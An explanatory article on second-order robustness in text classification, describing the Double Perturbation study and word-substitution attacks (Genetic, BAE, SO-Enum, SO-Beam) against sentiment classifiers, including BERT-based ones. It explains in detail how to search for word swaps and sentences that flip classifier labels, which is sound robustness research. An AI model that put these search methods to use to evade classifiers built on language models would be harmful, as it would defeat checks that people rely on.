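# Second-order robustness in text classification: finding sentences whose label flips when one word is swapped

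## How text classifiers are tested with word substitutions

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "favorable review" and "unfavorable review". It is robust if its label stays the same when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers usually measure this by replacing some of the words in labeled sentences with synonyms and counting how often the classifier's label changes. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) sets out a stricter standard, second-order robustness, which also requires the classifier to be robust on natural sentences near those in the test set. Its test reuses most of the components of the older tests, including the dataset and the list of synonyms.

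### Scores, labels and review sentences

Much of this research uses film reviews. A sentiment classifier gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sentence is positive. The label is positive if the score is above one half and negative if it is below. Papers usually print the label and score together, so a score of 0.06 appears as "94% negative". One of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained rated "a fast, funny, highly fun movie" 94% positive, and 97% positive with "enjoyable" in place of "fun". Almost any substitution moves the score a little, but it causes a flip, or a change in the predicted label, only when the score crosses one half.

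The sentences come from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Human annotators supplied the labels, and SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences. In the samples shown on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, "the worst film of the year" is labeled negative and "a funny, triumphant, and moving documentary" is labeled positive. A less obvious positive example is "a cultural wildcard experience: wacky, different, unusual, even nutty".

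Hugging Face lists 67,349 training, 872 validation and 1,821 test entries for SST-2. Christopher Potts, one of the treebank's authors, counts only 3,610 positive and 3,310 negative full sentences in its training part, so most of the 67,349 must be fragments, such as "hide new secretions from the parental units". Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included SST-2 in *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language understanding tasks. The labels of the official test part are hidden, and Zhang and colleagues used the 872 validation sentences as their test sentences.

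A neural network computes with numbers, so each word is first converted to a vector, which is a list of numbers. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, uses 300 numbers per word. The vectors are computed from statistics on which words occur together in large bodies of text, so words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The simplest classifier in these studies, the bag of words, averages the sentence's word vectors and passes the average through a small network that outputs the score. Other designs (convolutional networks, LSTMs, Transformers) also use word order. In all of these designs, "film" and "movie" have similar but not identical vectors, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that a sentence keeps its label when one word replaces the other.

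### Where the synonym lists come from

A substitution test needs a rule for which words may replace which. Similar word vectors are an unreliable guide to synonyms because antonyms often have similar vectors too, a problem that Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) describe in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. People write "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant" in nearly the same contexts, so the GloVe neighbors of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Similarly, the nearest neighbor of "east" is "west". A test built on such neighbors could replace a positive word with a negative one and then count the classifier's correct change of label as an error.

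Mrkšić and colleagues' remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing word vectors using 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from two lexical databases. It moves the vectors to minimize a cost with three parts. The distance d between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so d is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

- Each pair of antonyms costs max(0, 1 − d), which falls to zero once the two vectors stand at right angles or further apart.
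- Each pair of synonyms costs d, which pulls the two together.
- Each pair of words that were close to begin with costs max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance. This keeps the adjustment from scattering words that the dictionaries do not mention.

The three parts have equal weight. Afterwards, the neighbors of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The opposites are gone, and the remaining neighbors are mostly synonyms. "Afford" is an exception, and the neighbors of "British" now include "BBC".

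*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used these vectors to limit a word's replacements to those of its eight nearest neighbors that lie within a distance of 0.5. The rule was applied to the text after each edit, so a word could be replaced several times, each time by a close neighbor, and end up far from the original. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) prevented this by basing the permitted replacements on the original sentence. It also excluded any replacement that made the surrounding text much less probable according to a language model. Zhang and colleagues reused this synonym list. The classifiers use different vectors from those used to build the list, so the list does not depend on what any particular classifier has learned.

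The test treats the word pairs in a predefined synonym list as interchangeable, but their quality varies widely. "Sometimes" and "occasionally" are a good pair because "a sometimes tedious film" and "an occasionally tedious film" mean the same thing. "Fans" and "stalkers" are a doubtful pair, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which "even horror fans" becomes "even horror stalkers". How much such pairs damage the results depends on human judgments of meaning, which the list doesn't contain.

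Giving all listed synonyms the same vector would make a classifier perfectly robust to substitutions from the list, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues, who defined synonyms as nearest neighbors, joined every word to its neighbors, and those to theirs, and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one group. Because that group contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", a classifier that treated its words as identical would be useless for reviews.

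### Adversarial examples and two ways to find them

An adversarial example is an altered version of a sentence that should keep its label but receives a different one. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example, in which a classifier built on the language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative. Ordinary classifiers are often confident in the correct label before a substitution flips it, at least on longer reviews. Jia and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with ordinary training and found that 92% of the reviews they flipped had started with more than 70% confidence in the correct label.

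A program can check whether the label changed but can't directly check whether it should have, so it relies on the synonym list or automatic filters for that.

Trying every combination of replacements is rarely possible. If ten words in a sentence each have eight permitted replacements, there are nine options for each word, counting the original, and about 3.5 billion versions of the sentence. For the longer film reviews on IMDB, Jia and colleagues put the median at 10³¹ versions. An attack is a program that searches through only some of these versions. TextAttack, the software that Zhang and colleagues used for their comparisons, builds an attack from four parts: a goal (here, any wrong label), a source of replacements, a set of constraints that each edited text must satisfy, and a search method. The attack success rate is the share of test sentences for which the search reaches its goal.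 Alzantot and colleagues started only from reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, so that its existing mistakes would not affect the measurement.

The Genetic attack keeps a population of 60 edited copies of the text and improves them over at most 20 rounds. To make an edit, it picks a word at random, favoring words with many close neighbors, and looks up the permitted replacements. It keeps the four that fit the context best according to a language model, then inserts the one that moves the classifier's score furthest toward the wrong label. The attack stops if the best copy's label has flipped. Otherwise, it carries that copy unchanged into the next round and creates the rest of the population from pairs of copies, choosing the more successful ones more often. It combines each pair by picking randomly between them at each word, then makes one more edit to the result. It can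 change at most a fifth of the words in a review. Against an LSTM on IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 52% for the same editing step without a population. One review went from 78% negative to 60% positive after edits such as "terrible" to "horrific". Twenty volunteers judged 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

The other attack in the comparison uses a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks. Given a sentence with one word hidden, the model returns a probability for each word that could fill the gap. BERT is the best-known example. The model's suggestions usually fit the grammar and context, but they may not mean the same thing as the hidden word. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good", where the model may well suggest "bad" if "good" is hidden.

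BAE, short for BERT-based adversarial examples, first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label drops. It then works through the words, starting with the one whose deletion caused the largest drop. For each word, it hides the word, takes up to 50 proposed replacements from BERT, and discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate program. If any remaining proposals flip the label, BAE picks, from those that do, the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the proposal that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. BAE doesn't use the synonym list, so it can also try substitutions that a classifier trained on the list wasn't trained to resist.

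Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on a sentence about a film that "resembles a bad high school production of grease". The Genetic attack produced "recalling a naughty high school production of lubrication". BAE changed one word, producing "a great high school production". The classifier scored both versions as 56% positive. The Genetic version is strained, but each replacement came from the list. The BAE version is arguably more positive than the original. If so, the new label is correct and the sentence is not an adversarial example, but it still counts toward the attack's success rate.

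### Measuring the edits, and what the scores cover

The number of words changed and the perplexity of the altered sentence both help show how heavily an attack has edited the original. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each word in a sentence from the words before it. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely words. Lower values suggest more natural text. Zhang and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-2, report medians because perplexity is erratic on short sentences. For example, they report 395 for "that's a cheat." and 6,740 for "that proves perfect cheat."

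On an LSTM with ordinary training, successful Genetic attacks changed 2.9 words on average and raised the median perplexity from 131 to 238. Successful BAE attacks changed 1.6 words on average and raised the median perplexity from 190 to 263. The starting perplexities differ because each attack succeeded on its own set of sentences, and because Zhang and colleagues ran the slow Genetic attack on only 100 sentences.

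A success rate depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. When Morris and colleagues ran several attacks against one BERT classifier on SST-2, the Genetic attack succeeded on 46.5% of sentences, BAE on 66.6%, and TextFooler on 94.8%. The rate also depends on which substitutions the attack allows. Their version of the Genetic attack checks fluency more strictly, and on IMDB it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with the 97% Alzantot and colleagues had reported, although the two groups attacked different LSTMs. A low rate can therefore mean a robust classifier or a weak search. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that finding an adversarial example is a separate problem from proving that there are none, and failing to find one is not a proof.

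A certificate is a proof that no allowed substitution, alone or combined with others, changes a given sentence's label. Jia and colleagues obtain such proofs by bounding the classifier's output over all the allowed versions of the sentence at once, without trying them one by one.

Even a certificate covers only the sentence it was computed for and the versions that the synonym list generates from it. Suppose a classifier has a certificate for "a deep and meaningful film", an example from Zhang and colleagues. Replacing "meaningful" with "predictable" gives another ordinary review sentence, but the certificate does not cover it because the two words are not synonyms. No attack has started from the new sentence either, unless it is also in the test set. A low attack success rate on the 872 sentences is some reason to expect a low rate on other reviews from the same source, but it does not rule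 out a flip in a sentence one word away from one that passed.

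## Stating the question: fix the word swap and search for the sentence

A first-order test fixes a sentence and searches for substitutions that change its label, while a second-order test fixes one word swap and searches for a sentence whose label the swap changes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a classifier rates "a deep and meaningful film" 99% positive, and the score is the same when "movie" replaces "film", so a first-order test limited to this swap finds nothing. But the classifier rates "a short and moving film", which differs from the original sentence by two words, 73% positive and "a short and moving movie" 70% negative.

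### The two problems in symbols

Let x₀ be a test sentence, y₀ the label human annotators gave it, and f the classifier, where f(x) is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The swap p = (p₁, p₂) replaces the word p₁ with p₂, and x ⊕ p is the sentence x after the swap.

| | First-order test | Second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | the sentence x₀ | the swap p |
| Searched for | the smallest series of substitutions δ | a natural sentence x within k words of x₀ |
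| Condition | f(x₀ ⊕ δ) ≠ y₀ | f(x ⊕ p) ≠ f(x) |
| Result | an adversarial example to x₀ | a vulnerable sentence x |

The sentence x must contain p₁ exactly once, so that there is only one way to apply the swap. The limit k sets the size of the neighborhood, and Zhang and colleagues use k = 2 and k = 6. A classifier is second-order robust if f(x ⊕ p) = f(x) for every x in the neighborhood of every test sentence. When k = 0, the neighborhood contains only x₀, and the test becomes a first-order test with a single permitted substitution.

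A first-order attack compares the classifier's output with the human label y₀, while a second-order search compares two outputs of the same classifier, because nobody has labeled the sentences it generates. A flip therefore doesn't show which of the two labels is wrong. If "film" and "movie" are interchangeable in "a short and moving film", one of the labels must be wrong, presumably the negative one.

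Zhang and colleagues call second-order robustness the stronger property, and in one sense it is. Suppose an attack makes three substitutions from the synonym list, one after another, and flips a sentence that the classifier had labeled correctly. The label must have changed at one of the three steps, and just before that step the sentence differed from the original in at most two words. If that intermediate sentence sounds natural, it is a vulnerable sentence, because a single swap flipped its label. So a classifier with no vulnerable sentences within two words, for any swap on the list, also resists every three-word attack whose intermediate sentences sound natural. The published test is weaker because it tries only one swap for each test sentence, so a classifier could pass it and still fail a first-order attack that uses other words.

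### Why the new sentence may mean something else

The previous section described two attacks on a review of a film that "resembles a bad high school production of grease". In principle, both had to preserve the review's meaning. The second-order search on the same classifier replaced "grease" with "musicals", which changes the meaning slightly, and the classifier rated the result 60% negative. Replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" in that sentence changed the rating to 67% positive.

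This example involves two kinds of edit, and only the word swap has to preserve meaning. The search first replaces "grease" with "musicals", which turns the test sentence x₀ into a new sentence x. Replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" then turns x into x ⊕ p. The test counts only the effect of this swap, so x and x₀ don't need to mean the same thing or even deserve the same label. In another published example, the search changed a complaint that a film "lacks both thrills and humor" into the statement that it "has both".

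For the same reason, x ⊕ p is not an adversarial example to x₀. An adversarial example should keep the label of the sentence it came from, and "a short and moving movie" need not have the same label as "a deep and meaningful film". "A short and moving movie" is an adversarial example to "a short and moving film", provided that the swap preserves the meaning. Human judges have to decide whether a swap does so, and it is doubtful for "bad" and "unhealthy".

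The test sentence still serves to keep the search close to the kind of text the classifier was built for, since a flip in a random string of words would be of little interest. Requiring the same stability for every possible input would be a form of global robustness, a much stronger requirement.

### A linear example

A hypothetical classifier with one weight per word shows where vulnerable sentences come from. It adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and labels the sentence positive if the total is above zero. The weights are +0.9 for "deep", +1.2 for "meaningful", −0.7 for "overlong", +0.1 for "film" and −0.3 for "movie". Every other word has a weight of zero.

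| Sentence | Score with "film" | Score with "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| a deep and meaningful … | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| a deep and overlong … | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The first sentence is positive either way. Replacing "meaningful" with "overlong" gives a vulnerable sentence.

The general rule takes two lines to derive. Write s(x) for the score of x, and w(p₁) and w(p₂) for the weights of the two words in the swap. The swap removes w(p₁) from the total and adds w(p₂), whatever the rest of the sentence contains, so

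s(x ⊕ p) = s(x) + Δ, where Δ = w(p₂) − w(p₁).

For the swap from "film" to "movie", Δ is −0.4, so the label flips exactly when s(x) is above zero and s(x) − 0.4 is not, or 0 < s(x) ≤ 0.4. For a swap that raises the score, the condition is −Δ < s(x) ≤ 0. In both cases, the vulnerable sentences lie in a strip of width |Δ| along one side of the decision boundary, the set of inputs that score zero.

The test sentence, at 2.2, is well outside the strip. Replacing "meaningful" would bring it inside only if the new word weighed more than −1.0 and at most −0.6. A harsher word would overshoot. With a weight of −2.0, for example, the sentence would score −1.0 with "film" and −1.4 with "movie", and both labels would be negative. The search must therefore find a sentence whose good and bad words nearly cancel. Many of the vulnerable sentences that Zhang and colleagues print are mixed in this way, including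 "a dirty, violent, highly fun movie".

The strip disappears only if the two words have equal weights. Otherwise, a vulnerable sentence exists whenever some natural sentence has a score in the strip, and with thousands of words to choose from, one often does. A single vulnerable sentence is therefore rather weak evidence against a classifier. Even a swap with Δ = −0.01 has a strip, though few sentences would fall into it. Telling a trivial weakness from a serious one requires other measurements.

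A test on given sentences can only check whether any of them happen to be in a strip. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, used a fixed set of synonym replacements, as a second-order test does, but applied them to a sample of about 200 short reviews. Their classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained further on SST-2. The replacements changed none of its labels and moved its confidence by only 0.0011 on average. But stable labels are not always a good sign. When a template inserted a negation into the reviews, as in "The movie was not good", the same classifier changed its label only 28.5% of the time.

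Swapping one word rarely flips the label of a given sentence if the rules for synonyms are strict. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a convolutional network trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Changing one or two words produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the network labeled correctly. In one, the attack changed "good" to "terrific" in a negative review that called "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film.

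### When the shift depends on the context

In a neural network, the same swap can have a large effect in one sentence and almost none in another. Probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1, so these effects are easier to compare fairly after converting each probability q to log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). Log-odds are above zero when the label is positive, so they can replace the score s(x). If the scores in the linear example are read as log-odds, the same shift of −0.4 lowers the probability of a positive label from 57% to 48% for "a deep and overlong film" but only from 90% to 86% for "a deep and meaningful film".

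In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the effect of replacing "film" with "movie" varies between sentences even after conversion to log-odds. In "a short and moving film", the swap lowers the probability from 0.730 to 0.303, a shift of about −1.8. In "a deep and disturbing film", it lowers the probability from 0.990 to 0.989, a shift of only about −0.1. A shift of −1.8 would have lowered it to about 0.94.

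The condition for a flip is the same as before, except that Δ is now a function of x, so the width of the strip varies. A search can therefore succeed by moving toward the decision boundary, into contexts where the swap has more effect, or both. A small shift in the test sentence also no longer guarantees a small shift in its neighbors.

HotFlip, the method Ebrahimi and colleagues use to choose substitutions, shows why the shift varies. It estimates how much a substitution would change the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is. The estimate is the slope of the loss with respect to the new word minus its slope with respect to the old one. For a linear classifier, the slopes of the score are the word weights, which are the same in every sentence. A neural network's slopes depend on all the other words in the input, so HotFlip has to compute them for each sentence and again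 after each edit.

Some networks are close to the linear case. For the robustly trained convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues report the scores before and after each swap, in both the test sentence and the vulnerable one. Replacing "fun" with "enjoyable" raises the log-odds by about 0.7 in "a fast, funny, highly fun movie" and by about 0.8 in "a dirty, violent, highly fun movie". Most of the published examples for this network are about as steady. The shift varies more in an LSTM with ordinary training. Replacing "old" with "longtime" raises its log-odds by roughly 1.8 in "the movie is just a plain old monster" and by 5.5 in "the movie is just a pretty old monster", where the output goes from 94% negative to 94% positive. These figures are rounded and come from a few successful searches. The two networks also differ in both design and training, so we can't tell from these examples which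 of those differences makes the shift steadier.

### Blind spots in image classifiers

Two years before *Double Perturbation*, two of its authors, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, worked on a similar test for images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied networks that had gone through adversarial training, which attacks the training images throughout training and teaches the network to label the altered images correctly. This method had worked well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. The researchers asked whether the protection extended to valid images slightly unlike the training data.

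They changed every pixel x of a test image to αx + β, with α slightly below 1 and β either 0 or a small positive number. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. Setting α = 0.9 and β = 0 makes the white strokes of a digit slightly darker and the black background slightly lighter. With β = 0.05 the strokes stay white, and the background moves a tenth of the way from black to white. People can still read the digits easily, and the networks classified the new images as accurately as the old ones.

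They then ran a standard attack on the changed images that the network had classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the label without moving any pixel by more than ε, the limit used in training (0.3 for the adversarially trained MNIST network and 0.1 for the others in the table). Because lower contrast makes all images more alike, they also reported results for a stricter limit, αε.

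| Network | α, β | Accuracy | Attack success, limit ε | Attack success, limit αε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1, 0 (original) | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| | 0.9, 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| | 0.9, 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| | 0.7, 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training | 1, 0 (original) | 86.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| | 0.9, 0.05 | 86.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
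| MNIST, certified training | 1, 0 (original) | 97.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| | 0.9, 0.05 | 97.4% | 86.4% | 80.7% |

The stricter limit removes most of the increase for the darker digits (α = 0.9, β = 0) but makes much less difference when the background turns gray. The last two rows are for a network trained with Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method, which can prove robustness around individual images. This network failed in much the same way.

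Zhang, Chen and colleagues call the changed images blind spots. They argue that training protects the regions around the training images and leaves gaps elsewhere. In support, they found that attacks on unchanged test images succeeded more often the further an image was from its five nearest training images, measured using the network's internal features. But by the same measure, images with lower contrast alone (β = 0, with α = 0.7 for MNIST and 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST) were hardly further away than the originals. Attacks on those MNIST images still succeeded 98.6% of the time, or 82% under the stricter limit. The measured distance therefore can't explain that increase, even if their general explanation is right.

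*OODRobustBench* (2023) later found a milder version of the problem across many more networks. It evaluated 706 robust image classifiers on data that differed from their training data. Robustness fell by 18% and 31% on average for two groups of CIFAR-10 classifiers, which label small color photographs, and by 24% for ImageNet classifiers.

A blind-spot image, like a vulnerable sentence, is a valid input that is not itself adversarial but has an adversarial example close by. The image test applies one preset transformation to every image and then allows any small change to the pixels, whereas the text test presets the small change, the swap, and searches for the input. A 7 on a gray background is still a 7, so the transformed images keep their correct labels and the table can include accuracy. Valid neighbors are harder to generate for text, because changing "meaningful" to "overlong" may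 change the correct label, and any edit to a sentence can break its grammar.

### Two other uses of "second-order"

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, had already used a very similar term for texts that fool the similarity model, the separate program that attacks such as BAE use to check whether a change preserves meaning. In his main example, the attack changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the similarity model gives the pair 0.93, high enough to accept the change. The classifier under attack correctly changes its answer, so it was the similarity model that made the mistake. A vulnerable sentence in Zhang and colleagues' sense concerns the classifier itself, but Morris's point is relevant to judging whether a given swap preserves meaning.

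In optimization, "second-order" refers to second derivatives, or curvature: how quickly a function's slope changes. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) uses curvature to find stronger attacks, and *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses limits on curvature to prove robustness. This sense has also reached research on word substitutions. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train text classifiers to have small slopes and low curvature. If a substitution changes the numbers in the word vectors by amounts δⱼ, their bound on the change in an output is

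Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where the numbers Mⱼ limit the slopes and the numbers Tⱼₖ limit the curvature. The method certifies given sentences against substitutions from a synonym list, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms it deals with first-order robustness.

The linear example shows that the two meanings differ. A linear classifier has no curvature, so every Tⱼₖ is zero, but it still has vulnerable sentences for any swap with unequal weights, provided that natural sentences fall in the strip. Curvature does affect how the strip varies, because a swap can have different effects in different contexts only if the network is curved. A limit on curvature therefore also limits how much larger the shift can be in a neighboring sentence than in the test sentence.

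## Generating nearby sentences and searching them for a flip

For each test sentence, Zhang and colleagues choose one swap, generate similar sentences with a masked language model, and check whether the swap flips the label of any of them. One version of the search, SO-Enum, checks every generated sentence that differs from the original by at most two words. The other, SO-Beam, allows up to six different words but follows only the most promising sentences. Both use only the classifier's outputs, so they also work when its parameters are secret.

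### Choosing the swap

A swap that replaces the word p₁ with p₂ is eligible if it is on the synonym list and p₁ occurs exactly once in the test sentence. The procedure runs the classifier on each word alone, as if it were a complete review, and chooses the eligible swap with the largest |q(p₂) − q(p₁)|, where q(x) is the classifier's probability that the text x is positive.

This is a sensible guess for the linear classifier described earlier, because the two words' scores alone reflect the difference in their weights, which determines the width of the strip. The guess is imperfect even there, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. "Film" and "movie", with weights of +0.1 and −0.3, would score 0.52 and 0.43 alone. Two strongly positive words with weights of +3 and +4 would score 0.95 and 0.98. The rule would select "film" and "movie", although the other pair has a strip more than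 twice as wide. In a neural network, the effect of a swap also depends on the sentence, which scoring single words can't measure. But the rule takes little compute, since it needs only two very short inputs per pair.

It also tends to select doubtful synonyms, because a classifier should score two words differently if they mean different things. For an LSTM with ordinary training, it chose swaps including "career" to "quarry" and "young" to "juvenile". For the robustly trained convolutional network, its choices included "engaging" to "engage", which turns "an engaging look" into "an engage look".

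The search uses only one swap for each test sentence. If it fails with "film" and "movie", another listed pair might still have produced a flip. The attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of test sentences that have a vulnerable sentence nearby for at least one listed swap, provided the sentences the search finds are natural enough to count.

### Generating the neighbors

A masked language model such as DistilBERT, the smaller version of BERT, generates the nearby sentences. It hides the first word of the sentence, proposes replacements, and builds one new sentence from each accepted proposal. It then restores the first word and does the same for each remaining word in turn. After this first round, every new sentence differs from the original in at most one word. A second round repeats the process on each new sentence, so the second replacement has to fit a sentence that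 already contains the first.

Zhang and colleagues filter proposed words by their logits, the raw scores that a language model converts to probabilities. Their generator accepts at most the 20 words with the highest logits, and only those less than 3 below the best. Because a word's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, a difference of 3 means that the best word is about 20 times as probable. If the best word has a probability of 30%, for example, the others need at least 1.5%. If the best word has more than about 95%, no other word can qualify. The generator therefore adds few variants at predictable positions but may add all 20 where many words would fit.

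The accepted proposals often include the hidden word itself, and putting it back leaves the sentence unchanged. This is why k rounds reach sentences that differ from the original in *at most* k words. The generator replaces words but never inserts or deletes them, so every neighbor has as many words as the original. For example, "A deep and meaningful film" can become "a short and moving film" but not "a moving film".

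Unlike BAE, the generator doesn't filter sentences by meaning, because they are allowed to differ in meaning from the original. It also receives no information about the classifier, so it doesn't target the classifier's weak points. The search does that afterwards by choosing among the generated sentences.

The number of candidates grows quickly. A sentence of 20 words has 20 positions with up to 20 replacements each:

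| Rounds | Most candidates for a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| 2 | 400² = 160,000 |
| 6 | 400⁶ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ |

These are upper limits. The probability cutoff removes many replacements, and different series of edits often lead to the same sentence.

### Checking every neighbor with SO-Enum

SO-Enum scores each candidate sentence once with each word of the swap and looks for a pair of scores on opposite sides of 0.5. It finds the vulnerable sentence closest to the original, so it changes two words only when changing one isn't enough. If the search fails, the swap flips none of the sentences that the generator produces within two words of the original, but it may still flip natural sentences that the generator leaves out.

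The method is practical only for small neighborhoods. With six rounds, a computer checking a million candidates per second would need about 130 years for one 20-word sentence in the worst case.

### Following the best candidates with SO-Beam

SO-Beam is a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates after each round and drops the rest. It starts from the test sentence alone and repeats these steps up to six times:

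1. Generate all the one-word neighbors of every sentence it has kept.
2. Score each neighbor before and after the swap. If the swap flips any of them, stop and return one that flips.
3. Otherwise, rank the neighbors by a loss and keep the 20 with the lowest.

For a 20-word sentence, the first round has at most 400 candidates, and each later round has at most 20 × 400 = 8,000, so six rounds need at most 40,400 checks. A complete search would need about 4 × 10¹⁵.

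The loss has to tell which sentences are close to a flip when none has flipped yet. The labels can't do this, because they are the same before and after the swap for all the remaining candidates. Zhang and colleagues use the probabilities instead. If f_min and f_max are the lower and the higher of the two probabilities, the loss is

L = −log(1 − f_min) − log(f_max),

with natural logarithms. It approaches zero as the lower probability approaches 0 and the higher one approaches 1, which is the greatest possible disagreement. It makes no difference which of the two words has the higher score.

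| Two scores | Gap | Flip? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.02 | no | 2.71 |
| 0.55 and 0.53 | 0.02 | no | 1.35 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.35 | no | 0.97 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | yes | 1.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.98 | yes | 0.02 |

The two ways of reaching a vulnerable sentence described earlier both lower the loss. The first is to move toward the decision boundary. From the first row to the second, the gap stays the same but both scores move toward one half, and the loss falls by half. The second is to move into a context where the swap has more effect. From the first row to the third, the higher score stays the same but the gap widens, and the loss falls by more than half.

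Approaching the boundary alone can lower the loss only to 1.39. If the swap had no effect, both scores would equal some q and the loss would be −log(q(1 − q)), which reaches this minimum at q = 0.5. Any lower loss requires a gap between the two scores.

The third and fourth rows show that the loss can rank a near miss ahead of a flip. The pair 0.95 and 0.60 has the lower loss, though both labels are positive. The search therefore has to check for flips separately, before it ranks anything. Only a loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a flip. If both scores are at or above one half, 1 − f_min is at most one half and f_max is at most 1, so the loss is at least log 2. The same holds if both scores are at or below one half.

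The logarithms are useful when the classifier is very confident. If one sentence scores 0.99 with either word and another scores 0.999, their scores are almost equal, but their losses are 4.6 and 6.9. For a confidently positive sentence, the loss nearly equals the lower of the two log-odds, so at first the search mostly moves toward the decision boundary.

### One search from start to flip

Zhang and colleagues print some intermediate sentences from the search that began with "a deep and meaningful film" and the swap from "film" to "movie". The losses in this table follow from their scores.

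| Round | Sentence | Score with "film" | Score with "movie" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a deep and disturbing … | 0.990 | 0.989 | 4.5 |
| 1 | a deep and moving … | 0.999 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 1 | a dramatic and meaningful … | 0.999 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 2 | a short and moving … | 0.730 | 0.303 | 0.68 |
| 2 | a slow and moving … | 0.519 | 0.151 | 0.82 |
| 2 | a dramatic or meaningful … | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.90 |

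None of the sentences from the first round flips, so the search keeps the best 20 and continues. In the second round, replacing "deep" with "short" in "a deep and moving film" produces the vulnerable sentence, "a short and moving film". "A slow and moving film" flips too, and the search returns the one with the lower loss.

The successful sentence came from "a deep and moving film", although "a deep and disturbing film" had by far the lowest loss of the three sentences shown from the first round. A search that kept only one sentence per round would have dropped "a deep and moving film" and missed this direct route to the flip. Keeping 20 guards against this, because a low loss in one round is only a rough guide to the effect of the next replacement.

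The classifier rates the last sentence in the table, "a dramatic or meaningful film", slightly negative even before the swap, so there is no flip to count. Oddly, "dramatic" and "or" turn a 99% positive sentence negative, but the test doesn't count label changes between the original sentence and its neighbors.

Other searches are much shorter. One review calls a director's first feature "a sensitive, overly well-acted drama". The robustly trained convolutional network rated it 54% positive, or 69% with "extraordinarily" in place of "overly". The search changed only the director's surname, from "birot" to "benoit", and the network then rated the sentence 53% negative with "overly" and 62% positive with "extraordinarily". The original was so close to the decision boundary that this irrelevant edit was enough to make the label depend on the word swap.

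### How long the searches take

Zhang and colleagues timed all four attacks on one RTX 3090 graphics card. These are some of the averages, in seconds per test sentence:

| Classifier | Genetic | BAE | SO-Enum | SO-Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 28.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Convolutional, robustly trained | 129.4 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 31.9 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
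| LSTM, robustly trained | 116.4 | 1.1 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 65.6 | 1.1 | 35.4 | 7.1 |

At these speeds, SO-Beam takes about half an hour to process all 872 test sentences on the ordinary LSTM, while SO-Enum takes more than eight hours on BERT. The Genetic attack would have taken about 31 hours on the robustly trained convolutional network, which is why it ran on only 100 sentences.

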